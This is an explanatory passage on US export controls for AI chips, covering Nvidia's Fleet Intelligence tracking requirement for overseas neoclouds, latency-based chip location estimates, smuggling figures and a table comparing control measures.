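Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement on 30 November 2026, a few days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate. Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, must now install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia had already made this a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

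TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that an open-source program on each server collects data about the chips, without changing anything, and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and newer chips, attestation also confirms that the components are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. The cloud company can then show US export inspectors which chips it has and where they are.

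Nvidia has developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to go there and back. China's nearest coast is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. But a circle of that radius covers about three million square kilometres, so the method can rule out a country but can't identify the building a chip is in.

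The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about as many as a single frontier training run uses. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not announced penalties for companies that don't comply.

When Nvidia first showed the software, Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement partly answers this objection. Smugglers still won't install the software, but if a neocloud's chips stop reporting, inspectors will know where to start investigating.

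Even a small leak in the chip supply would be enough for a small group. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that identified $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. At $40,000 each, that would be about 335 chips, enough for more than 80 groups to have four each.

### Rules on who may buy or rent

US export rules mostly control who can buy chips. By January 2026 the Trump administration had said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, with 25% of the money going to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). That month's export rules imposed the customer checks and laboratory tests that Astral Codex Ten describes. These conditions matter less for the H200 now because Nvidia has stopped selling it to China, according to Eastland.

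A remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that serves customers from countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. This closes a large gap in location rules, since a company in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it controls | Restricts customers' code? |
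|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | In use | The chip's own low-level software | No |
| January 2026 export conditions | Adopted | Sale | No |
| Remote-access rule | In force | Sale to data centres, according to whom they serve | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use, and compulsory for neoclouds outside the US | Reports identity and location | No |
| Chip Security Act | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes | Location or inventory | No |
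| AI Overwatch Act | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes | Sale and remote access | No |
| FlexHEG rulesets | Proposed | Workloads | Yes |

The remote-access rule comes closest to controlling how people use chips, but it depends on where a customer comes from, not what the customer runs. An approved customer can still load any model, with or without its safeguards. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did restrict what customers computed, but Nvidia imposed it on its own products for commercial reasons. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip or change what it does, according to Jacobs, so a group that deleted the software would still have working chips.
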